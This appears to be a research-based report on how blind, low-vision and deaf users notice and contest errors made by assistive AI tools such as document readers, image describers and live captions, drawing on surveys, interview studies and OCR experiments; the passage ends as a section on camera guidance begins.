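# Explainability and Contestability in AI Assistive Technologies: What Users Want When an Output Looks Wrong

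## Why errors in assistive AI are hard for their users to see

Assistive AI tools give disabled people access to print, images, speech or sound. For example, a blind person can point a phone at a letter and hear the text, and a deaf person can follow a meeting through automatic captions. Users often have trouble noticing the tools' mistakes because they cannot see the page or hear the speech they would need to check the output against. Researchers have proposed two broad remedies. Explainability means giving users information about how or why a tool produced its output. Contestability means letting users challenge the output and have someone check it, correct it or take responsibility for it. Both ideas come mostly from work with people who could examine the evidence themselves.

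### Four kinds of tool

Document readers photograph a page, convert the image into machine-readable text (optical character recognition, or OCR) and read it aloud. People commonly use them to read mail. Seeing AI, a free phone app, reads mail aloud and answers questions about a scanned page, such as the price of an item on a receipt, according to Microsoft's *Seeing AI app launches on Android*. Google's Lookout, a similar app for Android phones, can scan documents and recognize currency, according to Gizmodo's *Seeing AI*.

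Image describers put a photo or the camera's view into words, for instance to tell a cook what is in a can. Newer ones, such as Be My AI in the app Be My Eyes, use a vision-language model, which takes an image and a question and answers in free text. Screen readers, which speak on-screen text or send it to a braille display, are adding similar features. Apple (2026) announced in May that VoiceOver, the iPhone's screen reader, would describe photographs and scanned bills more fully and answer follow-up questions. The image descriptions arrived with iOS 27 in September, and the blind blogger LUCA (2026), in *勝手に選出👑iOS 27の便利な新機能Top3*, listed them first among the release's useful additions.

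Live captions use automatic speech recognition (ASR) to turn speech into text as people talk. Otter is a standalone app that does this; Apple's Live Captions covers phone calls, FaceTime and conversation in the room, according to an Apple support page. Sound recognisers send an alert when they detect particular noises. Apple's version covers 15 sounds, and a user can add a doorbell by ringing it repeatedly beside the phone, as MacRumors explains. In Apple's *All Day Long*, a film about disabled parents, a deaf mother's watch shows "Water Running" and she finds the kitchen sink overflowing.

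Many people use these tools every day. *Innovation for Access* (Hanuschock and Silverman, 2026) reports on a 2025 American Foundation for the Blind survey of 1,735 US adults, 1,070 of them disabled. Of the 290 blind and low-vision respondents who used AI descriptions, 93% used them to read text and 51% used them at least daily. Of the 54 deaf and hard-of-hearing respondents who used AI captions, 54% used them daily.

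### From the camera to the voice

A document reader captures an image of the page, recognizes the text, formats it and reads it aloud, and errors can enter at every step. The best collection of real errors is in *Misfitting With AI* (Alharbi, Lor and colleagues, 2024), which draws on interviews with 26 people, all but one of them totally blind, about the apps they used daily or weekly.

Errors can start with the photo, which may be blurred, taken too close or aimed past the edge of the page. Round objects are especially hard to photograph. One interviewee had to keep turning a prescription bottle because its label curved out of the camera's view. If the photo leaves out a line of the label, the listener won't hear that line, even if every later step works perfectly.

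Recognition is the step at which software finds characters in the picture. An "m" and an "rn" look alike in many typefaces, so the "dot com" in a web address came out as "dot corn". A snack's name came out as "Heetos". Recognition works less well on less familiar material. One interviewee tried an edition of the Quran with Arabic and English side by side, and thought the app had read the Arabic as random letters and lost the English too.

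The recogniser produces raw recognised text, which software then reorders, reformats or rephrases so that a person can listen to it. This formatting can introduce its own errors. One work document gave a date as "10/01", meaning 10 January. Seeing AI recognised the characters correctly, but its spoken version asked for the paperwork by October 1st. Layout causes similar trouble. Alharbi and colleagues think the software gives priority to text on the same horizontal line, which works for a single column but fails on many other layouts. Someone trying to bake from the back of a brownie box heard a little nutrition information, a couple of lines of the recipe, then more nutrition information.

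The last step, converting the output to speech, can leave out anything that isn't text. One interviewee who used Seeing AI to read forms heard the text beside a checkbox, but the app didn't announce the checkbox itself or the blanks for answers.

Captions can go wrong at several points between microphone and screen. A television in the background can interfere with the audio, and an accent or a technical term can cause recognition errors. Live captions can also change after they are displayed. Apple's Live Captions may go back at the end of a sentence to add punctuation or replace a sound-alike word, as Cult of Mac notes, and a reader who has already moved on can be left with the earlier version. One deaf or hard-of-hearing respondent in Hanuschock and Silverman's survey would happily have traded speed for quality. Sound recognisers show only a label, or nothing at all, so users who rely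 on them can't tell a missed alarm from no alarm.

Vision-language models make these steps hard to tell apart. A respondent in the same survey photographed a tube of topical medicine, asked how to use it, and was told to chew four tablets twice a day. The answer doesn't show whether the model misread the tube, picked up print from something nearby, or made the directions up. Which remedy would help depends on the cause. A warning about a bad photo helps only with capture, and seeing the raw text would have exposed the October date but perhaps not the tablet instructions.

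### Errors that sound right

Users who cannot check what is really on the page, in the scene or in the speech rely heavily on whether an output is plausible, although they also have other checks, from touch to a second app. Plausible errors are therefore the dangerous ones. The respondent with the tube caught the mistake because ointment isn't chewed, and "dot corn" is just as easy to catch, but an incorrect deadline of October 1st is harder to notice because the date is plausible. Fluent answers may make this worse. One of Alharbi and colleagues' interviewees worried about believing an output more readily because it sounds human.

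The difficulty of noticing errors also affects the statistics on harm. In Hanuschock and Silverman's survey, 21% of blind and low-vision users of AI descriptions said that a mistake had harmed them, compared with 9% of sighted users. For captions, the figures were 24% of deaf and hard-of-hearing users (13 of 54) and 4% of nondisabled users. One person saw the wrong date for their own naturalisation ceremony. Hanuschock and Silverman suggest two explanations for the higher rates, that these users cannot check the original and that they use the tools for more important things, such as medical and financial papers. The survey cannot separate the two. It also counts only harms that people traced to an error, so someone who missed an appointment because of a mistake but never learned why would have answered no.

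Disabled users were more likely than nondisabled users to rate AI descriptions "mostly accurate" (59% against 52%). Undetected errors could explain this, but so could other things, such as disabled users spending more of their time on tasks that the tools do well. The pattern was reversed for captions (50% against 59%), but nine in ten of the disabled caption users could hear, so the comparison provides little evidence about deaf people.

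Users who notice a failure may still misjudge its cause. Sakib, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Blind and Low-Vision Users*, interviewed six people in the United States and found that they tended to blame themselves. One said "It's garbage in, garbage out" and attributed failures to poor lighting or holding the camera at the wrong distance. These are sometimes the cause, but a person who cannot see the photo cannot tell whether the photo or the model's prediction is at fault. If they assume it is the photo, they will retake it and not question the model. Six interviews are too few to show how common this is, though an interviewee in Alharbi and colleagues' larger group also doubted their own "picture taking skills". *Beyond Being Accurate* (2026) attributes users' overestimation of these tools to design rather than poor judgment, because the systems give them no accessible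 way to detect errors.

### Explanations assume a user who can look

An explanation is information about how or why a system produced an output. For a prediction from a table of figures, two common methods, SHAP and LIME, list how much each figure contributed. For images, a common method called Grad-CAM lays a heat map over the picture to mark the regions that contributed most to the answer.

In *The Perceptual Gap*, Choudhury (2026) objects that a heat map highlights parts of an image, but a blind user may be unable to perceive the image at all. Choudhury calls this mismatch between the user's senses and the form of the input and explanation a perceptual gap.

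The gap has two parts, and they are easy to run together. One is format. A heat map is visual, so a screen reader cannot convey it, but a designer could put it into words. The other is harder. Take an item that one of Alharbi and colleagues' interviewees scanned, a supermarket pack of corn on the cob wrapped in cellophane. The app's answer was "possibly ice pop or possibly ice cream bar". Suppose that a heat map had lit up the shiny wrapping. A sighted shopper would see the corn, know that the answer was wrong, and learn from the map what had probably misled the model. The map did not catch the error; the shopper's view of the corn did. Now put the map into words: "the answer relied mainly on the shiny wrapping in the centre". A blind shopper can hear that sentence perfectly well, and it fits an ice cream bar as comfortably as it fits corn. (The interviewee did catch the mistake, by feeling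 the package.)

Translating an explanation into speech or braille makes it accessible, but it helps users check the output only if it mentions something they can test. Choudhury suggests sorting the parts of a description by whether touch, hearing or smell could confirm them. Users usually can't confirm colour this way, and they can confirm the background of a photo in their own home but not in the street. A verbal explanation can also be wrong itself or emphasise the wrong detail.

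Choudhury judges the gap to be milder for deaf and hard-of-hearing people. Some explanations of audio are already visual, such as spectrograms, which plot the frequencies in a sound over time, and reading is faster than listening. But this eases only the problem of format, because a deaf person reading a caption with a note attached still cannot hear what the speaker said. Deafblind people face the problem with both sight and hearing, and there is very little research on them.

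Few studies of AI explanations have included these users. *Who Benefits from AI Explanations?* (Peixoto, Pandey and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 79 studies from 2019 to 2024 that tested explanations with users. Three mentioned accessibility, chiefly colour blindness, and only one included participants who reported any visual impairment. Choudhury searched four leading venues for research on accessibility and human-computer interaction and found 147 papers that matched terms for disability, AI and explanation, but kept only five after reading them, then added five from elsewhere. The search probably missed some relevant work because it left out words such as "trust" and "uncertainty", which returned too many results to read, but the shortage still looks real.

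### Disputing a reading, disputing a decision

The usual setting for contestability also fits assistive tools poorly. Peixoto and colleagues introduce explainability as a protection for citizens whom an automated system may have judged with bias or by an unfair or unlawful criterion. A refused loan is the typical case. The applicant knows their income and debts, often better than the bank does, and can argue that the bank had the facts wrong or applied a bad rule. If the challenge succeeds, the decision changes.

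A misread label raises a different kind of dispute, about what is printed on the tube rather than about rules or fairness. The user wants the correct reading, usually within seconds, and typically has less evidence than the machine, which at least has the photo.

Users can sometimes tell that an output is wrong. One of Alharbi and colleagues' interviewees owned a T-shirt with a picture of an Apsara, a dancer from the interviewee's own culture, and the app described an animal. The owner knew this was wrong because they had no shirt with an animal on it. Another interviewee asked Be My AI whether the "hiking pole" in a photo was actually a white cane, and the model still called it a hiking pole. These users knew the right answer but had no way to get the error corrected. A single case can also involve both sorts of dispute, as when a tool misreads a tax form and the tax authority then acts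 on the wrong figures.

### A hundred labels

Whether any feature helps depends on what "help" means, and the word "trust" causes confusion here. Overreliance means accepting wrong outputs, while calibrated trust means judging outputs case by case, accepting the right ones and doubting the wrong ones. Calibrated trust is very different from trusting all outputs less, as a constructed example shows.

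Suppose an app reads 100 labels and gets 90 right. Ana accepts every reading, including the 10 errors. Ben has heard that AI makes things up, so he doubts 30 readings at random. On average, 27 of those are right and 3 are wrong, so he accepts 63 right readings and 7 wrong ones. Carla doubts 12 readings, 9 of which are wrong.

| User | Readings doubted | Right readings accepted | Wrong readings accepted | Wrong share of accepted readings |
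|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0 | 90 | 10 | 10% |
| Ben | 30 | 63 | 7 | 10% |
| Carla | 12 | 87 | 1 | about 1% |

Ben accepts fewer errors than Ana only because he accepts fewer readings. Each reading he accepts is as likely to be wrong as one of hers, and he set aside 27 good readings to avoid 3 bad ones. Carla, the only one with calibrated trust, set aside 3 good readings to avoid 9 bad ones.

A general warning pushes people towards Ben's position. Apple advises users not to rely on VoiceOver and Magnifier (its camera app for people with low vision) in high-risk situations, for navigation, or for diagnosing or treating a medical condition. The advice may be sound, but it applies equally to every reading of a medicine label, right or wrong. People do adjust to the stakes without being told. One of Sakib and colleagues' interviewees double-checks medicine but does not care whether a can holds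 Coke or Pepsi. Checking this way puts the effort where a mistake would hurt most, but it doesn't show which medicine label the app misread.

A confidence score, a number showing how likely an output is to be right, could in principle separate correct readings from errors. The score is calibrated if outputs marked 80% are right 80% of the time. To help Carla find errors, it must also differ between readings that are likely to be right and readings that are not. If an app marked every one of these 100 readings "90%", its score would be calibrated, but she could not use it to pick out any of the errors.

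The same arithmetic applies to experiments that count how many readings people accept. Ana accepts 100, Carla 88 and Ben 70, so a study that counted any drop from Ana's level as progress would rank Ben above Carla. To tell them apart, researchers have to use outputs they already know to be right or wrong, and count separately how many of each a person accepts.

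## How people check an output today, and what they ask for

Blind people who rely on these tools have developed their own ways of checking them, mostly without help from the software. The fullest account comes from Alharbi and colleagues, who recruited through the National Federation of the Blind, a US membership organisation. More than 300 people completed the recruitment survey. The researchers contacted about 50 of them, trying to include people of colour, trans and non-binary people and older adults. They interviewed 26 over Zoom in September and October 2023, only one of whom was over 65. They asked participants for three examples in advance, covering outputs they felt sure of, were unsure of or doubted, so that the interviews could start from real outputs rather than opinions about AI in general.

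All 26 participants used Seeing AI. Thirteen used TapTapSee, which names objects, ten used KNFB Reader, which reads documents, and nine used Envision AI, which does both. For help from a sighted person, 22 used the volunteers on Be My Eyes, and 16 used Aira, a paid service whose trained agents look through the customer's camera. Only seven had Be My AI, which was still in beta. Seeing AI, TapTapSee and Aira all added conversational features based on large language models after the interviews. The study therefore describes people checking a label or a page of text more often than a fluent paragraph written by AI.

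### Four ways of checking

People learn how well a tool works by trying it on things they already know. One interviewee used Be My AI in a familiar bar, and the description included brands that the bar didn't sell. The interviewee thought the model had found one tequila, predicted another beside it, and made one up. A test like this shows people where the tool fails so they can avoid using it for those tasks, but it doesn't check any answer they need. Another interviewee wouldn't use AI to look for stains on clothes or dropped items.

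*The AI Quagmire* (Silverman, Whistler and colleagues, 2026), the first report on the American Foundation for the Blind's survey, found that 92% of respondents said they had learned to use AI by playing with it on their own. Only 9% had taken an online course, though 37% would have preferred one. What people learn by playing can also go out of date. For example, anyone who learned how Seeing AI behaves in early 2023 did so before it had a language model. *Everyday Uncertainty* (Tang et al., 2025), an interview study of 20 blind screen reader users, lists "constantly changing capabilities" among the difficulties of generative tools.

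People can sometimes check a particular answer by touch or sound. Seeing AI called one interviewee's dress shirt light blue, but the interviewee was fairly sure from the material that it was the lavender one. Another interviewee shakes cans to tell beans from tomatoes. These checks are quick and need nobody else, but they only work on things within reach that feel or sound different, which rules out print.

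Designers can slightly extend what people can check by touch. In *I didn't know how to read a map, but now I can*, Liu, Dua and colleagues (2026) built a map on a laptop trackpad that vibrates when a finger crosses into a building or park, while a conversational agent answers questions about the area. Their 14 blind and low-vision participants could check the agent's spoken directions with a finger. The agent and the trackpad use the same map data, so users can detect when the agent misreports the map, but not when the map is out of date.

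Sighted people can settle most questions, though relying on them has drawbacks. Be My AI described a vending machine in a school's staff room to a teacher who worked there. This seemed odd to the teacher, who had worked in several schools and never come across one in a staff lounge, but a colleague confirmed that the machine was there. Without the colleague, the teacher might have dismissed a correct answer because it seemed implausible. Interviewees asked about small things in passing, such as the colour of a shirt on the way to university, and planned ahead for important ones.

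Asking a person also means showing them the document. One person interviewed by Alharbi and colleagues had their father work out where to point the camera on a utility bill, so that the app would read the amount due without capturing the account number. Silverman and colleagues asked users of AI descriptions who or what they would prefer to read sensitive print. Sixty percent of blind and low-vision users preferred AI to a human reader if the tool neither saved nor shared the image, but only 16% did if it shared images with a technology company. Users may therefore not want a second opinion on a bank statement, because either a neighbour would read it or another company might receive a copy.

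The remaining method is to compare apps and devices. One interviewee reads letters from college with Seeing AI and then with a portable scanner. The teacher from the staff room asked Be My AI for the extension number of a work phone, to give to family for emergencies. The teacher then dialled the number and reached the school counsellor's line.

Dialling the number was a better check than asking a second app, because it tested the answer against the phone system. A second app gives only another reading, which may disagree with the first. One person who used TapTapSee and Seeing AI was left wondering whether an object in the room was a clock or a hat. In Silverman and colleagues' survey, a blind or low-vision job applicant had to answer test questions about pictures and used ChatGPT to describe them. The descriptions kept changing, and the applicant thinks this may be why they didn't get the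 job. Sometimes no second app is suitable. When Be My AI listed the buttons on a grill in the wrong order, the grill's owner couldn't check with Seeing AI, which reads text, because the buttons were marked with symbols.

### How many errors people catch

Interviews can reveal how people check an output, but they are a poor guide to how well the checking works, because people can't report errors they didn't notice. In *Understanding How Blind Users Handle Object Recognition Errors*, Hong and Kacorri (2024) tested this directly by having people check outputs at home. They interviewed 12 blind and low-vision people aged 32 to 70 before giving them the task. The researchers delivered 15 grocery products, an iPhone and smart glasses with a camera, and observed over Zoom. Some products were easy to tell apart by touch, but others, such as Coca-Cola and Diet Coke or two flavours of LaCroix sparkling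 water, felt nearly identical.

Participants picked up a product, photographed it and listened to the label given by an app called URCam. The researchers had trained its recogniser on 3,375 photos that blind people had taken of the same products. If the app's confidence was too low, it returned "Don't know" and the participant took more photos until it gave a label. The participant then judged whether the label was right and said how sure they were. Everyone went through the 15 products twice.

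The app was right 76% of the time. The averages below cover the 29.5 judgments per person that the study reports.

| App's label | Participant's judgment | Average number per person | Participant certain or very certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 21.8 | 90% |
| Right | Wrong | 0.8 | 40% |
| Wrong | Right | 3.7 | 84% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 3.2 | 76% |

On average, participants caught 49% of the incorrect labels, with large differences between individuals, and accepted about 96% of the correct ones. If they had accepted every label, 23% of the labels they accepted would have been wrong. Their checking reduced this to about 14%. When they rejected a label, they were right about four times in five, but they didn't reject labels often enough.

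Participants' certainty was little help in finding the errors they had accepted. They felt certain or very certain about 90% of the right labels they accepted and 84% of the wrong ones. Even a perfect recheck of only the labels they felt uncertain about would have missed about five in six of the accepted errors.

Hong and Kacorri attribute the missed errors to products having a similar shape, texture and weight. Chicken broth and diced tomatoes were easy to tell apart because the broth moves like a liquid. One participant noticed a mistake with the two LaCroix cans only when the app called both of them apricot.

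Participants didn't get better at catching errors with practice. They caught 51% in the first round and 46% in the second, a difference that was not statistically significant, though twelve people are too few to rule out a small improvement. They did become faster, taking 4.2 seconds to judge a label instead of 6.8. They also became less certain about right and wrong labels alike, partly because the app sometimes gave different labels to the same product.

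The 49% figure shouldn't be applied directly to daily life. Participants had to judge every label and had heard the list of 15 products beforehand. People don't check this carefully at home. On the other hand, some of the products were very similar, little depended on the answers, and the task centred on a single app rather than the mix of scanners, helpers and second apps that people use in practice. Four participants were legally blind, and at least one used her remaining vision. The app also gave only short labels, and Hong and Kacorri expect errors to be harder to find in the long descriptions that vision-language models produce.

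*I'm Always a Little Skeptical of It* (Perera, Ananthanarayan and colleagues, 2026) offers some support for that from office work. The researchers watched blind screen reader users check what generative AI had done to a spreadsheet. Participants said they never fully trusted the output, and they all checked it, but they often missed visual mistakes such as incomplete charts or wrongly coloured cells. Their general wariness didn't help them work out which cells to inspect.

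### How often people check

After the task in Hong and Kacorri's study, eight of the 12 participants disagreed that finding errors had been difficult. Interviews before the task had covered 20 pairings of a participant with an app they used regularly. In nine pairings, the participant never verified the output, and one explained, "if it says it's a $5 bill, I believe it". In another nine, participants checked occasionally or less often. Some of those who didn't verify argued that mistakes were easy to spot anyway, especially in text.

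Unchecked errors stay hidden, which probably explains why people don't check more. Indifference doesn't explain it, since people said they cared about misrecognitions in 16 of the 20 pairings. In six pairings the person reported never encountering a misrecognition, but Hong and Kacorri point out that people may not have perceived every error. Another participant said, "If it's wrong, I wouldn't know." Someone who rarely checks will find few mistakes and so have little reason to check more.

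In the American Foundation for the Blind's much larger survey, 79% of blind and low-vision respondents used AI visual descriptions. Hanuschock and Silverman analysed the answers of 622 description users, 290 of them blind or low-vision. Of the 622, 8% called the descriptions extremely accurate, 57% mostly accurate, 29% somewhat accurate and 1% not at all accurate, while 4% weren't sure. The survey covered only people who used AI at least occasionally, so it leaves out anyone who avoided AI entirely because they distrusted it.

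Hanuschock and Silverman don't report how often people check, but they quote people who had checked or meant to start. One had used AI to help with tax forms that didn't work with a screen reader, and avoided serious filing mistakes only by going over the information with a human. The respondent whose app recommended chewing tablets from a tube of ointment has stopped using AI for such tasks and will "always confirm with a human". Silverman and colleagues also mention blind and low-vision participants who ask sighted people to verify image descriptions, but don't say how many do so. The best available numbers on checking are therefore the 20 pairings in Hong and Kacorri's interviews, which come from only 12 people.

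There is even less evidence about other groups. In the same survey, 64% of the 842 caption users thought human captions were better than AI captions, and 14% preferred the AI ones. But only 54 of these users were deaf or hard of hearing, and the question was about quality, not whether they checked the captions. Alharbi and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Huang and others in which deaf and hard-of-hearing people asked hearing people they trusted whether a sound alert had been false. Johnson, Lewis and colleagues (2026), in *I Don't Trust it, but I Use it*, held seven focus groups with 20 people who had a range of disabilities. The title suggests that people other than blind users also use AI they distrust.

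### High stakes, barcodes and repeated photos

Checking everything would take too long, so people have to choose what to check. Sakib and colleagues interviewed six people, five women and one man, who had all used generative AI. One of them had a clear rule, which was to double-check medicine but not soda.

The same person usually takes three or four pictures of an object from different angles to be sure what it is: "If it says 'bottle' three times, then I believe it." This is a sensible way to catch errors caused by a blurred photo or a bad angle, but it gives less protection when the model makes the same mistake from every side.

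Another interviewee scans a can's barcode first. If the barcode identifies the product as beans, the interviewee listens for whether the AI also describes it as beans. The app looks up the barcode number instead of guessing from the can's appearance, so if the two results disagree, the AI description is more likely to be wrong.

Barcodes help only if a blind shopper can find them and the database includes the product. One of Alharbi and colleagues' interviewees, who lives next to a small Mexican shop, spent about six minutes finding the barcode on a product, and Seeing AI then reported that it couldn't recognise the product. A respondent to the American Foundation for the Blind's survey had similar trouble with packages from discount stores. A barcode also identifies only the product, so scanning it doesn't provide the expiry date or the pharmacist's instructions.

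A third interviewee gives up on the AI and calls a human volunteer if its answers about a document or money seem strange. *More Than Just Access* (Dey, Saifuzzaman and Akter, 2026) found a similar pattern among 19 blind and low-vision people, who were happy to use AI for drafting emails or making presentations but preferred a person for financial, medical and navigation-critical information. This agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from independent studies, because the two share two authors and some people may have taken part in both. Both studies recruited mainly through the National Federation of the Blind and used nearly identical entry criteria.

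Sorting tasks by stakes is reasonable, but Dey and colleagues point out that users must then know in advance which answers will matter. A routine letter can contain a deadline. They also found that people checked most easily when they already knew the subject. One participant caught a measurement error because of background knowledge, not because the tool flagged any uncertainty. They conclude that people have the least to check an output against when they most need the tool. That fits Hong and Kacorri's results, in which touch revealed the error with the tomatoes but not the one with the Diet Coke.

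### Blaming the photo

When the people Sakib and colleagues interviewed noticed a failure, they tended to suspect their own photography, a habit the researchers call self-blame bias.

The suspicion that a poor photo caused the error is often fair. Nine of Hong and Kacorri's 12 participants found it hard to frame a picture, and Alharbi and colleagues cite research in which vision systems were much less accurate on blind people's photos. But a poor photo isn't necessarily the photographer's fault. Alharbi and colleagues argue that developers often train these systems on sighted people's images, so the software suits the way sighted people aim a camera. If a tool for blind people fails on the kind of photo they take, it has a design problem, even if a better photo would have prevented the error.

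Six interviews can't show how common self-blame is, and some users don't accept the blame. One totally blind respondent to the American Foundation for the Blind's survey complained of "always being told there isn't enough light when I'm sure there should be". This person received feedback on the photo but didn't believe it. That suggests that telling users about image quality will settle whether they are to blame only if the feedback is reliable.

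### What users ask for

The requests below come mostly from blind and low-vision people in the United States, and some rest on one or two voices.

- Blind users want camera guidance that tells them which way to move the phone and how far, and Hanuschock and Silverman found that an accessible way of taking pictures was the largest theme in blind and low-vision respondents' suggestions.
- People who read forms and timetables want to know about the tables, checkboxes and blank lines on the page as well as the words.
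- Some want a percentage or a word such as "possible" to mark a doubtful output, while others distrust such numbers or have no time for them.
- Some are curious about the reason for a mistake, but one of Alharbi and colleagues' interviewees, speaking of racial errors in AI, didn't care why they happened and wanted them fixed.
- Users disagree about length: one of Sakib and colleagues' interviewees wants a short answer with an option to hear more, some survey respondents want fuller descriptions, and Mirchandani (2026), in *AI can describe a picture, but it still struggles*, reports a University of Maryland study in which Be My AI often gave lengthy answers instead of the detail people needed.
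- Many want to question a description as they would question a sighted helper, for instance by asking whether a blue shirt is dark or light.
- One Be My AI user wants to save its answers in one place so as to compare them later.
- Users want a way to report mistakes, but some would welcome a quick prompt after each answer, others would find it maddening, and one thinks companies should pay for the work.
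- Deaf and hard-of-hearing respondents want to give captioning software context in advance, control its pace and correct its errors so that it learns.
- Survey respondents want more privacy, though one cared less about it than about hallucinations because "all of our data is out there anyway".

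## Showing what the system captured and the raw text it recognised

Seeing AI told an interviewee in Alharbi and colleagues' study that paperwork marked "10/01" was due by October 1st, but the writer meant 10 January. The app had recognised the characters correctly and then formatted the date wrongly.

"10/01" is ambiguous on paper too, but a sighted reader can see that and settle it from the sender's habits or another date in the letter. The spoken version hid the ambiguity. The same thing can happen with 132 dates a year, every one whose day is 12 or lower and differs from the month. (Alharbi and colleagues' own explanation of the case has the two date formats the wrong way round.)

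Hearing "one, zero, slash, zero, one" would have exposed the problem and given the listener a reason to ask which month was right, though it wouldn't have told them. A button for hearing the raw text would need careful design because speech software often expands dates and abbreviations itself. The user could hear "October 1st" again unless they stepped through the characters one by one or read them on a braille display.

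### Why columns come out scrambled

A recogniser returns pieces of text, each with a box giving its position on the page. Speech presents text one piece at a time, so software has to join the pieces into a single sequence. Alharbi and colleagues suspect that this is done line by line. The example below applies that rule to a small invented medicine label with two columns.

| Text found | Distance from left edge | Distance from top |
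|---|---|---|
| Adults | 5 mm | 5 mm |
| take 2 tablets | 5 mm | 10 mm |
| every 4 hours | 5 mm | 15 mm |
| Children | 45 mm | 5 mm |
| take 1 tablet | 45 mm | 10 mm |
| every 6 hours | 45 mm | 15 mm |

A program that works line by line would take these steps:

1. Group the pieces that are the same distance from the top, which gives three lines of two pieces each.
2. Put the lines in order from top to bottom.
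3. Within each line, put the pieces in order from left to right.
4. Join everything together and send it to the voice.

The listener hears "Adults children take 2 tablets take 1 tablet every 4 hours every 6 hours". Every word is correct, but the order is jumbled, so the listener can tell that something has gone wrong. If a language model then tidied the string into "adults and children, take 2 tablets every 4 hours", the listener would lose the only sign of the error.

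The program could read this label correctly if it instead looked for a vertical strip with no text and read everything to the left of the strip first. But that rule would scramble a timetable. Two rows reading "Monday, Biology, Dr Shah" and "Tuesday, Chemistry, Dr Lowe" would come out as "Monday Tuesday Biology Chemistry Dr Shah Dr Lowe". One of Alharbi and colleagues' interviewees had this sort of trouble with a class schedule and had to keep wondering which class went with which professor. The gaps in the label and the timetable look alike, so the software has to take some account of what the text means before it can choose a rule.

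The raw text alone does little to help here, because the system recognised the words correctly but the listener doesn't know where they are on the page. It would be more useful to let people move around the page by column and row, much as screen readers already let them move between table cells on a web page.

The raw text of a form would omit blank fields and checkboxes, just as Seeing AI's spoken version did, because text recognition detects only characters. To announce a blank, the tool needs a separate detector for lines and boxes, which researchers may not have made a priority. Alharbi and colleagues cite a review by Gamage and others which found that blind people wanted help with tasks such as completing paper forms, while researchers concentrated on other things. No blind people took part in 82% of the studies in that review.

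### Errors that cover their tracks

People cope well with slips such as "dot corn" for "dot com", and one interviewee described correcting them as "second nature". The wrong word doesn't fit, so a listener can work back from it to what the page said.

Vision-language models make fewer errors of this kind because they also draw on patterns common in written text. Given a smudged web address, a model will probably produce "dot com", which is right. Relying on these patterns becomes a problem when the page contains something unusual, such as a rare surname or a reference code.

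Lee, Ak and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?*, measured how often this happens. They took 1,455 single-page documents in English, Chinese and Korean and altered about 5% of the characters, for instance by shuffling the letters inside a word or swapping in look-alikes such as "rn" for "m". They then made a clear image of each altered page and asked 15 systems to transcribe it. Many of the systems returned "problem" when the page showed "prbolem", which a faithful transcription would have kept.

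On the English pages with shuffled letters, 24% of GPT-5.4-mini's errors on the altered words restored the original spelling. The share was 59% for olmOCR, a vision-language model built for reading documents. Tesseract and docTR, two conventional OCR programs, never restored the original spelling. Google's Gemini-3-Flash didn't either, so vision-language models don't inevitably rewrite altered words. Errors were fairly rare, and olmOCR got about 5% of the shuffled words wrong.

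The alterations also led to errors in words that had not been altered. One small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, misread 0.4% of words on the clean English pages, but 2.9% of the untouched words on pages where other words had shuffled letters. In a separate test, the researchers highlighted one word and asked the same model to read it, and it sometimes answered with a prominent word from elsewhere on the page. On a listing for an audiobook about the keto diet, the highlighted word was an altered "health", and the model answered "keto". A listener could not work out "health" from "keto" the way they could work out "com" from "corn".

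Two other papers suggest the same. *When Semantics Mislead Vision* (2025) reports that models that accurately read meaningful words in photos of scenes fail when meaningless strings replace those words. *When Low CER is Not Enough* (2026), a study of historical Uruguayan documents (CER is the character error rate), warns that relying on language patterns may become a liability when the print has badly deteriorated. Such print resembles a blurred photo of a label more closely than Lee and colleagues' crisp pages do.

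Lee and colleagues altered only words containing no digits or symbols, so their main test provides little evidence about doses, dates and amounts of money. They also ran a smaller test on 150 real product documents, in which systems had to find ten-character codes that mix letters and digits. Systems that first transcribed the page with OCR software and then passed the text to a language model had a median score of 93.5% on a measure that counts both missed and wrong codes. Models that worked directly from the image had a median of 68.6%, though the best reached 93.8%. A blind person reading out an account number over the phone has a similar need and would probably do better with the two-step approach.

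Evidence from people's homes is harder to interpret. Garg, Morgan and colleagues (2025), in *It's trained by non-disabled people*, surveyed 86 blind and low-vision people in the United States who regularly use AI to describe images. One respondent had heard "completely different names of medicines" from those on the packet. Another tool described canned pears as canned peaches, in a household where the husband is very allergic to peaches. These accounts don't show whether the model rewrote the text or never read it, but in both cases the user heard a plausible product name. More than half the respondents said they checked product descriptions with a sighted person "rarely" or less often.

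### Asking for the text exactly as printed

The obvious request is for a verbatim mode. Lee and colleagues tested a simple version by instructing two small models to transcribe everything exactly as it appears and not to correct any words. This removed roughly 30% to 50% of the extra errors caused by the altered text. It also made the models slightly worse at reading clean pages, with the error rate rising from 0.29% to 0.66% in one and from 0.25% to 0.34% in the other.

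Anyone using a chat-based tool can type the same instruction, and it is probably worth doing for a name or a code. But a blind user can't tell whether it worked, because a rewritten word sounds as fluent as a faithful one. Conventional OCR gives a stronger guarantee, and Lee and colleagues recommend it, or carefully chosen document models, wherever literal text matters. However, Tesseract, a conventional OCR engine, got about 40% of words wrong on the clean Korean pages.

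Seeing AI already has more than one mode for reading text. One of Alharbi and colleagues' interviewees switched to Short Text when Document mode gave the message "No image visible" for a sheet of paper, and Short Text detected the text. But Short Text suits only short pieces, because it starts again from the top whenever the camera moves.

Listening to raw text takes time, and people may still miss the errors. The best evidence comes from dictation, a related problem. In *Exploring Blind and Sighted Users' Interactions with Error-Prone Speech and Image Recognition*, Hong (2021) had sighted people listen to a synthetic voice reading a speech recogniser's transcripts of dictated phrases, and they missed more than half of the errors. In a follow-up with 52 people, listeners did best at 200 words a minute with a 150-millisecond pause between words. The pause reduced the number of multi-word errors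 they missed by a third. Hearing the phrase twice took longer and made no significant difference to accuracy.

OCR errors may be easier to hear than speech recognition errors. Speech recognisers confuse words that sound alike, whereas OCR confuses words that look alike, such as "corn" and "com", which sound different. Digits are an exception, because a wrong digit sounds as natural as the right one. Many screen reader users also listen much faster than 200 words a minute, and Hong's results with sighted listeners don't show how many errors these users would catch at their usual speed.

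Lee and colleagues' English pages average 599 words, so listening to one at 200 words a minute takes about three minutes. Hearing it spelled out would take far longer. Raw text therefore makes most sense on request, when someone needs to check a particular date, name or amount. A tool that marked words it may have misread could help people choose where to listen.

### Guiding the camera

Raw text can reveal only what the camera caught, so users also need help with taking the photo.

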